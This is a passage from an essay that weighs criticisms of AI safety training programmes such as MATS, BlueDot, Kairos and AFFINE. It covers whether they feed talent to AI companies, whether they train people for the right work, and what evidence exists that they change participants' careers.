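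The objection concerns applied training in the sense of training that places people in jobs. It is much weaker against a course that aims only at understanding, or against a programme that places people mainly outside the companies, even if all its participants spend their days running experiments.

### Joe Carlsmith's defence

Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. In a post explaining the move, he conceded most of what critics say about the company. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for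 building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

Carlsmith first defends the company, arguing that a frontier developer can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting sensible regulation. He believes Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He expects this to outweigh its contribution to the race between developers, and feels worse when he imagines the current situation without Anthropic, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

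He also argues that he could be right to join even if the company does harm overall, provided his own work there does good. He knows people who do safety work at companies he trusts less, and thinks they are right to stay.

He also considers the view, close to Elmore's, that safety-minded people should focus on restraining AI development and can do that best from outside the companies. He agrees that restraint is extremely important. But most plans for it delay development so that somebody can learn how to make advanced systems safe, and he doesn't want to rely entirely on an indefinite halt.

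Derek Shiller, who debated the question with Ellen, gave more everyday reasons for having safety staff inside a developer. These employees can keep track of what the company is doing, and capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried. If the company behaves recklessly, an employee can blow the whistle or at least leave a record of the warnings. Ellen said whistleblowing would decide the matter for him. He saw no sign that the staff would resist dangerous work in future if they weren't resisting it already.

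Carlsmith makes a good case for his own decision to join Anthropic, but programmes mostly train people at a much earlier stage in their careers. He had published many of his views before he joined, and calls himself lucky to have done so, because colleagues at an AI company may gradually change what a person believes. He also negotiated terms under which Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He says he will see it as a strong reason to leave if he can't write as much as he wants. A recent MATS graduate is unlikely to have either the published views or the bargaining power. The graduate would also be of little use as a whistleblower at first if, as one critic expects, developers share their most sensitive information only with senior staff.

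Carlsmith's argument about his own contribution is also harder to apply to a programme. One person can reasonably ask whether one more safety researcher at Anthropic would help, but a programme that sends many has to consider their combined effect, including drawing people away from non-profits, governments and other companies. He accepts that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the field's talent and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it.

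### Safety work that makes products sell

An unreliable AI system is often a bad product, so research that makes it reliable may also make it profitable. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which a company could sell only after fixing the fault. Fixing it is clearly an improvement if the fault was the only danger. But critics fear that a safety method will work well enough on today's models for companies to sell them, and that the companies will spend the proceeds on much more capable models on which the method fails.

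Their favourite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, which also did much to turn language models into useful chatbots. *A rocket interpretability analogy* quotes the argument that ChatGPT could never have grown to 100 million users so quickly without being helpful.

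The post's title draws an analogy with the Apollo programme, part of a space race that took up 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. A rocket that can land at a chosen spot on the Moon uses much the same technology as one that can hit a Soviet city, and the engineers presumably preferred to focus on the Moon. In the same way, a researcher who works out what happens inside a model may also show its developer which parts are inefficient. The post cites Hyena, an alternative to the usual language model design that needs less computation, whose designers reported using interpretability benchmarks to evaluate it.

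A reply to *A rocket interpretability analogy* gives a simpler reason for this research's popularity. People can define a manageable project and quickly see whether it works, which is rarely true of the research that might matter most for far more powerful AI. The commenter thought commercial incentives explained only a small part of the popularity, and that the research's lack of use for capabilities so far might even make it less attractive to funders. This seems a fair answer on motives, but it doesn't address what a developer could do with the results later. One benchmark for one design is weak evidence on that question either way.

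Defenders also point out how small the safety field is. One commenter compared over $600 billion a year of investment in AI with less than $0.2 billion spent on safety, and concluded that doubling the safety effort is far easier than noticeably increasing the effort on AI as a whole. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave a higher estimate for safety in 2025, about $550 million, but AI investment would still be more than a thousand times as large. On this view, researchers who add a little to both will make a far bigger difference to safety.

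That is persuasive about an average researcher, who is one of many people whose work might improve a product, but less so about rare ideas. Most AI investment goes on things like chips and data centres, and a technique invented by a few people can make all of that equipment more valuable. Training models on human feedback appears to have been such a technique. One defender accepts this and thinks the acceleration was worth it, since researchers can't learn to align advanced systems without seeing what those systems look like and how companies train them. Others would rather have delayed the race for as long as possible and used the time to work on alignment in advance.

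The objection applies quite directly to training that is applied in the sense of experimental. ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches are also useful for general AI development. A fellow who spends three months on mathematical theory is much less likely to produce anything that helps an AI company's next product, and a fellow who drafts regulations may well delay it.

### Research that slows the careful

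A different argument reaches a similar conclusion by assuming nearly the opposite about what safety research does. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, whose title uses the field's slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, starts from these premises:

- developers with more capable AI will improve it faster than developers with less capable AI;
- cautious developers will improve theirs more slowly than reckless ones;
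- reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe;
- unless the safety movement also has a strong policy and advocacy branch, cautious developers will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose than reckless developers will.

Suppose researchers show that a new model needs another month of testing, but no law requires it. A cautious company runs the tests and loses a month, while a reckless one carries on. The reckless company then has the better model, which attracts more investors and helps to build the next one, so the gap widens and eventually the most reckless company leads. With less safety research, the cautious company would have run only its own few tests and stayed close enough to overtake with a lucky breakthrough. If the research had been backed by an enforced testing requirement, every company would have had to wait.

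The post calls the second premise perhaps the weakest. It concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their differences over safety, and argues only that this may not last. There is some evidence against the premise. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on caution, had released models that outperformed OpenAI's and Google's best on key software engineering benchmarks, and that its commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some top engineers. If caution helps a company hire, a cautious company may not fall behind its competitors.

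The argument that safety research makes cautious companies fall behind is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that it helps sell products. If a technique makes a model more useful, a reckless company would adopt it too, so a cautious company wouldn't fall behind by using it. Some research costs developers money and some earns them money, so research might still do harm in both ways, but a critic has to say which kind a programme teaches. The argument about falling behind applies much better to tests that delay a release than to human feedback.

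The last premise also assumes that the strength of regulation does not depend on research. Legislators can require a test only if somebody has invented it, and evidence that models fail it is one of the better reasons for requiring it. Cutting research could therefore weaken regulation too. The post's advice is milder than its title. It recommends putting more money and people into lobbying, advocacy and policy, and taking them from research only if necessary. Horizon, GovAI and the Talos Network already train people for some of that work, so the argument supports their programmes. It counts only against technical programmes, and only while nobody makes the reckless companies comply.

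### A good name

Safety staff can be useful to a developer even if their research achieves nothing, which Ellen calls safety-washing. He argues that a company can use the appearance of being serious about safety to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and market its products. He also warned 80,000 Hours that companies might point to their alignment work to avoid stricter rules.

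Journalists outside the field have found some support for the objection's claim about recruitment. Fortune (2024) described "the lure of doing right by humanity" as a hiring advantage for AI companies, and suggested it might help the federal government too. The following year's report on Anthropic listed attractions other than safety, including researchers' autonomy, flexible work and the popularity of Claude among software developers, so it is unclear how many engineers joined because of the company's good reputation. Neither report shows that safety staff have helped a company escape regulation, which would be a much more serious charge.

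Shiller asked Ellen whether he would prefer AI companies to have no safety staff. Ellen's answer was more qualified than his title suggests. He would welcome employees who limited both what the systems are for and who may use them, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. He opposes hiring people for roles he considers close to ceremonial, in which they can't hope to keep up with the growth of the models, and would rather the companies admitted that they were scaling recklessly. Shiller agreed that researchers with good alternatives should avoid a purely ceremonial job, but did not think it at all obvious that safety research at the big companies was ceremonial. They disagree mainly about how much safety teams achieve. If the teams achieve a good deal, a company that has one deserves some of the credit it gets.

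Holden Karnofsky, who now works at an AI company, adds that one developer's withdrawal would not shame the others into stopping. He expects that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, some of its rivals would be delighted, partly because they could hire more of the people who want to work at the frontier. This is a reply to the demand that Anthropic stop, but it doesn't explain why training programmes, which could send people elsewhere, should help Anthropic recruit.

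Elmore publicly accused Carlsmith of selling out when he joined Anthropic. Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”* cites the journalist Mordechai Rorvig's account of how her criticism affected his own thinking about the move. Carlsmith had foreseen that people might read his decision as an endorsement of Anthropic and wrote partly to limit that. He did intend some endorsement, since he feels better about working there than at some of its competitors. But he also said that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic seemed to be, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. Anybody who reads his long post will see how qualified his support is, but a politician or a customer is more likely to hear only that someone well known for worrying about AI has joined the company.

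Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, and a theorist or policy expert can improve a developer's image as much as an engineer can. The objection therefore applies to any programme whose alumni join the companies, whatever it taught them, and may also apply to people who never join. One critic wrote that so many effective altruists work at Anthropic that their movement no longer scrutinises it properly. Another commenter doubted this and pointed to published criticism of the company's safety policy. Carlsmith lists a reluctance to speak out against Anthropic among the possible downsides of concentrating so much talent there. He says he won't feel obliged to defend the company, or to speak up every time he disagrees with it.

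## The objection that programmes train people for the wrong work

A programme could prepare people for work the field doesn't need even if none of its graduates went to the AI companies. Some critics say there are already more junior researchers than anyone can use. Others say that short programmes steer people away from the hardest questions, or that participants pick up one community's assumptions from their mentors.

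### Too many junior researchers

In 2025 a recent graduate of a selective fellowship for school-leavers published a complaint about the programmes available afterwards, having applied to them for six months without success. The critic later spent about 30 hours researching the system and found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety. Only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Since research fellowships are the usual way in, many people now in policy, advocacy or management first had to prove themselves at research, and may not be using their best skills. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding at government work and never find out.

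The critic imagined two applicants for a senior job managing people. One went through MATS, became a researcher and then managed other researchers. The other has an MBA and managed staff at a technology company before discovering AI safety. The critic expected employers to choose the MATS graduate because the fellowship looks like proof of commitment. A reader who had done a lot of hiring would make the same choice, but because they had taught researchers to manage people and could not teach a manager enough about the technology to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching maths to non-technical people at one organisation, all of whom dropped out. This is a good defence of technical training for people who will lead technical teams, but it doesn't apply to recruiters, event organisers or press officers.

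In April 2026, Kairos staff made the argument from the employers' side in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, drawing on their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior leaders in the field. By generalists they mean people who manage, recruit, organise and start projects. Kairos reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for other work may attract hundreds of applications but at most five suitable people. Professionals from outside the field can fill finance and legal jobs, but Kairos thinks programme managers and people in similar roles have to know the field well enough to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss.

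Kairos estimated that about 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and that seven other fellowships would produce about 300. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts about hiring, gives the same range for research, so the two figures probably come from the same source. The range very likely includes part-time programmes such as SPAR, since even MATS takes only about 120 people a round. It also counts people twice if they do two programmes.

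Research fellows outnumber generalist fellows by seven or eight to one, which roughly matches the split in jobs. Kairos says that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do generalist work, a ratio of perhaps ten to one. The case for a shortage of generalists therefore depends on what employers say about hiring, which Kairos reported in the same post that announced a programme for generalists.

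The figures are better evidence that there are too many beginners. Suppose 4,000 people do research and their number grows by 25% a year, the rate Ryan Kidd of MATS reported in 2025. The field would add 1,000 researchers a year, fewer than half the number who finish a fellowship each year. Some fellows return to a degree or join another programme, but that only delays when they need a job.

MATS had already asked employers what they needed in late 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with funding turned promising beginners away and looked for people who could work almost alone from the start. They relied more on references from colleagues whose judgement they knew than on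 degrees, interviews or even publications.

AI tools seemed to be raising the level of skill required even further. Experienced engineers notice when a tool has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone else has to rewrite it. Employers expected to want fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. At the AI companies, some safety jobs consist of adding a new safeguard to a product without making it worse at anything else. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff, and no outside fellowship can teach the work.

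Kairos and MATS agree that beginners are plentiful and experienced people scarce, but they don't quite agree about research. MATS's interviewees still mostly wanted "iterators", who quickly run experiments on somebody else's research agenda, and existing programmes already train people for that. The interviewees also saw growing demand for "amplifiers", who manage projects and turn research into action, much like Kairos's generalists. So the interviews support training more generalists but don't show that generalists are the largest gap. MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions. One reader, worried that people would train for jobs that never appeared, asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, and MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

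Żurek reaches similar conclusions, but partly from the same evidence: she warns that most of her review rests on material from Kidd and MATS. She adds two shortages that get less attention, in information security and research management. Nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, which very few programmes teach. Research managers are hard to find, though they don't need to be great researchers themselves.

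### The programmes for generalists

Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency, which brought 27 people to Berkeley from June to August 2026. Residents spent the first few weeks refining their own project proposals and meeting people in the field, then carried them out with a budget and a mentor from an organisation such as Redwood or METR. Some could stay for another three months. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, residents built a directory of talent for several organisations to share, supported university groups and worked as chiefs of staff. Two of them, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who were thinking of moving into AI safety.

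Kairos hopes that within 12 months most residents who want a job will be working full-time at an organisation it considers impactful. Nobody will know whether this has happened until the summer of 2027, although Kairos already calls the first cohort successful.

MATS opened its Founding and Field-Building track on 28 September 2026. Fellows spend ten weeks, or 12 from the winter round, starting an organisation or programme with advice from people who have done it, including Dewi Erwan of BlueDot. MATS, which has trained ten cohorts of researchers, says in *Founding and Field-Building* that the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to take charge of them.

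Both programmes could reproduce the problem they are meant to solve. An employer with nobody to supervise a junior researcher will often have nobody to supervise a junior operations manager either. It may be more reluctant to hire the manager, because a bad operations manager can disrupt the whole organisation, while a bad researcher mostly wastes a mentor's time. Kairos replies that employers won't trust untested people with such jobs, and a residency is somewhere to test them. That seems right for the first job, but three months of running a project won't produce a head of operations. Employers say they can't find people with decades of experience. Ochotnicka, who welcomed the residency, pointed out that such people often have families, jobs and mortgages and can't move to California for a summer.

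### Questions that fit into three months

A more basic complaint is that the programmes teach people to do research that won't matter. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He asks readers to imagine two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp.

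Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if it could fool every sensor its overseers rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly decides she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on whatever produces results quickly.

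Wentworth thinks many people avoid the hard problems even without this pressure. A researcher wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. The researcher then justifies this, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful progress or that future AI will solve the rest.

The programmes' own advertisements are some evidence for the first part of this objection. AIAF (2026) offered six places on an eight-week fellowship where every team would work towards a post on the forum LessWrong, and a paper if the research supported it. MATS lists more than 200 publications and 12,300 citations among its achievements. Its extension gives people time for harder questions, but admission depends on having a strong project, so Bob would have a much better application than Alice.

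But Wentworth concedes that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes they mostly aren't, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Alice and Bob are invented, and nobody seems to have counted how many fellows start on theory and give it up. One later reviewer of his post said that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he dismisses is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found the account of people flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought that good research can also come from curiosity, without confronting the whole problem directly. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* explained the neglect of theory differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered mathematical work on alignment, had in effect declared defeat, and many people concluded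 that all such work was hopeless.

People usually defend experiments by arguing that the technology itself advanced through them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written in 2023, argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had been empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment would probably progress the same way. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, also objected to his sweeping dismissal of other people's work. The organiser thought that alarming demonstrations probably influence policy far more than long theoretical essays, and quoted a colleague's warning that it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful, untested ideas. Another theorist replied that both kinds of work are valuable, but that an extra person would contribute more by working on theory because so few people do it.

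That last argument seems the most useful for a training programme, since nobody has to show that experiments are worthless to make it. But acting on it takes people who can do the theory. Wentworth puts the necessary ability at roughly that of a physics postdoc and, having tried to train people, believes there is no substitute for years of technical study. On that view, lengthening MATS would achieve little if it kept admitting the same kind of applicants.

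### Programmes for theory

Iliad, a programme that shares the conference's name, recruits mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Its month-long course in London, described in *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, has 20 daily modules of about six and a half hours each. The modules include machine-learning engineering and mechanistic interpretability as well as mathematical theories of how networks learn. Iliad then added three fellowship cohorts to start before the end of the year, because it expects powerful AI soon and wants people in the field quickly (Iliad, 2026). The October fellowship lasts 11 weeks, which is about the length that critics of MATS complain about, even though Iliad is a programme for theorists.

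AFFINE tried to remove the pressure to produce anything. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to gather about 35 people in a Czech chateau for a month, and up to $1.6 million to support about ten of them as fellows for the following 11 months. AFFINE expected no new research from the month and thought it very likely that even the fellows would find no promising direction. It still hoped to produce people who understood the alignment problem, could explain it to governments and could start sensible organisations. A private donor paid for the month-long seminar, which took place in spring 2026 with 30 participants.

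According to the organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE*, participants suspected that they would be judged on output after all, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled that the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through and told everybody to stop, because they were concentrating far too much on having something to show. Good mentors were scarce here as well, so participants offered through an app to teach one another particular topics, and did much of their learning around whiteboards.

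Participants rated the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers say that these scores don't matter and that they have no way to measure what they most wanted, freedom of thought. That is honest, but donors still can't tell whether participants spent their month in a chateau thinking deeply or just enjoying themselves.

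Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, doubted beforehand that the seminar would work. His own students had either switched to manageable but unimportant problems or turned to reading and linear algebra, where the next step was clear. He thought AFFINE had no account of the mental skills involved or of how to teach them. Mateusz Bagiński, one of its organisers, answered that the organisers knew about these difficulties and would try to teach the skills, though he didn't expect most people to acquire them. Mayer named only one person who had seriously attempted such training on any scale, Wentworth, who had done so as a mentor at MATS. A short fellowship can therefore include this kind of work if a mentor insists on it, but few mentors do.

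AFFINE's organisers also argue that AI is rapidly getting better at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, which will leave people to find the right questions. MATS's interviews give this some support. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. These employers aren't followers of Wentworth, and they still want iterators today.

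### One community's assumptions

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the journalist Celia Ford describes how safety researchers built their own system for training, funding and publishing, partly because universities were too slow. This system relies on a small circle of donors, and in Berkeley and London the same people often work, live and socialise together. Ford worries that groupthink can pass for truth there. Transformer is part of this circle too, and the article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

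The article's most relevant evidence about training concerns mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field that studies language by computer, complained that eager trainees ignored the established conferences and tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. If he is right, programmes have been training people in what a few influential people favoured. Google DeepMind was already pulling back from some of this work when the article appeared.

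Insiders also decide who gets hired. Alex Altair, who had just chosen people for a new research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. MATS's interviews suggest that this preference is common. Employers put a lot of weight on references from people they knew and little on those from professors, who tend to call all their students brilliant.

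Generalists face the same barrier. Kairos counts commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety among its basic requirements, so its finding that at most five applicants in hundreds are suitable partly reflects how few people already belong to the AI safety community. When a reader of *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* brought up recruitment, Kairos replied that its outreach had focused "very intensely" on organisers of effective altruism and AI safety groups.

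Żurek wrote that outside AI safety there are almost no pools of people with experience of building a field. Two commenters on her review found that hard to believe. One listed environmental, labour, religious and civil rights movements with decades of practice, and noted that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is over 130 years old and has chapters in every state. Żurek had already explained that she meant such people are hard to find because they share no job title or professional community. That may be true of "fieldbuilders", but hardly of people who have run a national campaign. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* similarly objected that people in the field interview each other about hiring problems when they could ask older fields how they solved theirs. The commenter added that the field calls all non-technical jobs "generalist"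 although each is a specialism.

People who run programmes disagreed about Ford's article. One, who had supported interpretability teams at AI Safety Camp when they became popular in 2021, agreed that the field focuses too much on quick progress within existing approaches and too little on checking its assumptions. Other Transformer readers thought the criticism was several years out of date. They pointed out that BlueDot now pays to advertise on LinkedIn, that most MATS fellows publish at a main academic conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tried hard to involve university researchers. One reader doubted that academia would look any less insular in a fair comparison.

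The conference papers are the best of these replies, if the claim about them is accurate, because anonymous academic reviewers are independent of MATS. Advertising is weaker evidence because the same people still choose among the new applicants it brings in. The curriculum also stays the same, so teachers, lawyers and doctors can all finish BlueDot's introductory course with the same ideas about AI.

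There is also a good reason for some of the selection. If ARENA stopped asking applicants about their motives, its classes would be less uniform, but more of its graduates might take their skills into capabilities work.

### Where the recommendations conflict

Ford's article ends by calling for people to engage with the world outside and earn its trust. One reader asked what she would actually do, so the entries on insularity below include both what critics have proposed and what follows from the criticism.

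| Complaint | Whom to recruit | What participants should produce | Who should judge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many junior researchers | Managers, founders and experienced staff | A working project or organisation | Mentors whom employers already trust |
| Too little theory | People about as able as a physics postdoc | Understanding, with no paper expected | Others who work on the hard problems |
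| Insularity | People from other fields and movements | Work that outsiders can read and test | Academic reviewers and other outsiders |

The sharpest conflict is over whether theorists should work apart from the present field. Wentworth wants them to form a mostly separate community so that the field's fashions don't distract them. The physicists he would recruit would bring in new ideas, but critics of insularity worry about groups that judge their own work and publish little. A journal or conference would expose the work to outsiders, but would also bring back the pressure to produce something reviewers can assess. Sandy Tanwisuth, commenting on AFFINE's proposal, suggested separate routes for empirical and exploratory work. That would protect the theorists, but someone would still have to decide when to stop funding them.

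Employers' wishes also conflict with openness. They asked MATS to have a mentor write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. This would help fellows without powerful friends, but it would also give one established researcher's verdict even more weight. Some employers wanted to observe fellows for longer than three months, while others suggested four-week trials that could screen four or five times as many people. The shorter trials would let in more outsiders but would be useless for judging someone like Alice.

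Kairos and AFFINE also disagree about what the field lacks. Kairos believes there are more good technical and policy ideas than people to carry them out, so a capable physicist might do more good by managing a project. AFFINE thinks researchers still lack the basic concepts to state the problem. If that is true, training many more managers would mostly speed up the wrong research. Funders can fund both kinds of work, but mentors with only a couple of spare hours a week have to choose between them.

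The critics mostly agree that programmes should look beyond students to people who already know how to do something difficult, such as physics, running a department or organising a campaign. Kairos is planning workshops for mid-career people, but it is also "doubling down" on university groups.

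## Whether the programmes change what people do

Supporters and critics mostly assume that the programmes change people's careers. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, looked for published evidence of this. She chose 17 programmes, used AI to find and extract their claims about results, then checked every figure against the live page.

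| What she looked for | Programmes that publish it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success fixed before a round began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

A comparison group is a set of people who resemble the participants but did not take part, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Without one, a programme can report where its alumni work, but it has to rely on their opinion or its own about how many would be working there anyway. The surveys that Asya Bergal's team ran for Coefficient Giving also lack a comparison group.

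The 17 entries cover only 14 organisations, because Thomas-Walters listed Kairos as well as three of its projects: SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project (a series of short workshops). She also counted only what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient had made several detailed studies of MATS's impact and kept them private. The studies may be good, but other donors can't use them and outsiders can't check them.

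Some of the most impressive figures appear only in advertisements. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. Thomas-Walters found no report from either programme to support these figures. MATS and ARENA, which do publish reports, make more modest claims and acknowledge more limitations.

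She also noticed that better-funded programmes tended to disclose less. AI Safety Camp, which has little money, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least flattering estimate. BlueDot, which has tens of millions of dollars, gave a percentage without explaining it. Kidd answered that the camp probably commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that programmes with secure funding had little reason to do the same. That is very likely true, but if programmes look for evidence only when they need money, a large grant removes their reason to look unless the funder asks for evidence in return. MATS is an exception to the pattern, since it is among the richest programmes and Thomas-Walters considered it one of the most open.

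Kidd at first suggested that a funder's private analysis might be better than an independent one, because few outsiders understand the research well enough to judge it. When others objected, he agreed that a capable independent team would obviously be better, and said he would help pay for a "GiveWell for AI safety" if he didn't have a conflict of interest. He worries that nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and that anything easier to measure may mislead. These problems make it hard to judge the quality of a fellow's research, but they matter much less for finding out whether the fellow works in the field and how many similar people do so without a fellowship.

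### What the programmes have counted

The clearest before-and-after figures come from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. The course received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. Staff reread the applications and judged that 18 of the 342 had already been working on AI safety. In January 2024 they surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and found 123 people working roughly full time on AI safety. The share had risen from 5% to 36% (the post says 37%).

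Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot says it helped them find useful jobs sooner and do them better, though it doesn't estimate how much sooner.

So BlueDot claims to have redirected about 6% of the group, which is much less than the rise from 5% to 36% suggests. Even that 6% is uncertain, because people who apply for a course on AI alignment presumably have some interest in the subject already, whatever career they put on the form. ChatGPT also came out during those two years, and the publicity around it may have drawn some of them to the subject. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with Dewi Erwan, later wrote that "people take your course because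 they're already interested in the topic", so the organisers can never know what participants would have done without it.

Searching online in the same way for the 108 applicants BlueDot rejected would have given a better estimate and added about a third to the work. If 25% of them had also entered the field by 2024, the course would look much less important than if only 5% had. The rejected applicants were probably weaker on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but it would have set an upper limit on it. At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each redirected person if all 20 cases are genuine and £30,000 if only five are.

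BlueDot also had no reliable record of who attended in 2022. The 36% is therefore based on everyone who was offered a place, and some of the careers counted may be those of people who dropped out after a week. BlueDot now tracks attendance and breaks up groups that people stop attending, so it could do a better study today.

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it asked. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, but according to the same page, only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. BlueDot may have trained a very large part of the field, the 25% may refer to a smaller set of recent graduates, or "impactful roles" may include many jobs outside AI safety, and the page does not give enough information to tell which.

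Arb Research, which assessed AI Safety Camp, tried harder to separate the people who needed the programme from those who didn't. It looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. It counted 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, leaving out the camp project and any work that followed from it. It then excluded everyone with previous research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have managed without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101.

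Arb also surveyed all 249 former participants, but only 24 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, which is 17% of those who replied, or 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for no one else. Arb gave more weight to its own search than to the survey, and was 70% confident that the true rate lay between 5% and 10%. The usually quoted cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher is the middle of Arb's range, which runs from $6,000 with the lowest budget and highest rate to $60,000 with the highest budget and lowest rate.

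Arb disclosed its conflicts of interest. The camp paid it $10,000, Arb's directors had been participants, and the organisers commented on a draft. Arb also named one of its own co-founders as a typical researcher the camp had produced. The main investigator, Sam Holton, wrote that he had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and was surprised by how many there were. His estimate comes mostly from publication records, which readers could check.

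BlueDot's 6% and Arb's 8% are close, and both are for cheap online programmes for people just starting out. The investigators had to guess who would have entered the field anyway, so the agreement doesn't prove much. Still, about one participant in 15 is a sensible starting estimate for programmes of this kind, and it is far lower than most advertised placement rates.

Others have modelled the benefits instead of following participants. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* expresses them in "quality-adjusted research years". Holton applied a version of this method to AI Safety Camp and estimated 333 such years per million dollars. A commenter then told him that the Center discounts the future by 20% a year and values a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist. Holton lowered his estimate to about 75 without any new information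 about the camp's participants, and noted that a three-year delay before people start work would halve it.

MATS takes people who are further along, and judges its effect on them mainly by surveying them. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Asked about their publications, 78% said these "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

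That last figure combines two very different answers, since someone who thinks a paper would probably have appeared can still say that it possibly wouldn't have. Publications also included LessWrong posts, which were the most common kind. About 85 alumni did not reply, and the 78% would have been about 36% if they had all disagreed or about 90% if they had all agreed.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come to MATS for no stipend, when the stipend was $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters thought this was possibly the most important number in the report. People willing to do research unpaid are very likely to enter the field anyway, so part of MATS's record may be due to selecting them well. This seems right about whether they would have entered the field, but it doesn't show that they would have done equally good work without the programme's mentors and peers, which alumni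 rated as its most valuable parts.

MATS also asked whether it had done any harm, and published some of the answers. One person thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another left feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. A third said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and were less than 70% sure the change was for the better. The third answer is good evidence that MATS changed that person's career, though not necessarily for the better.

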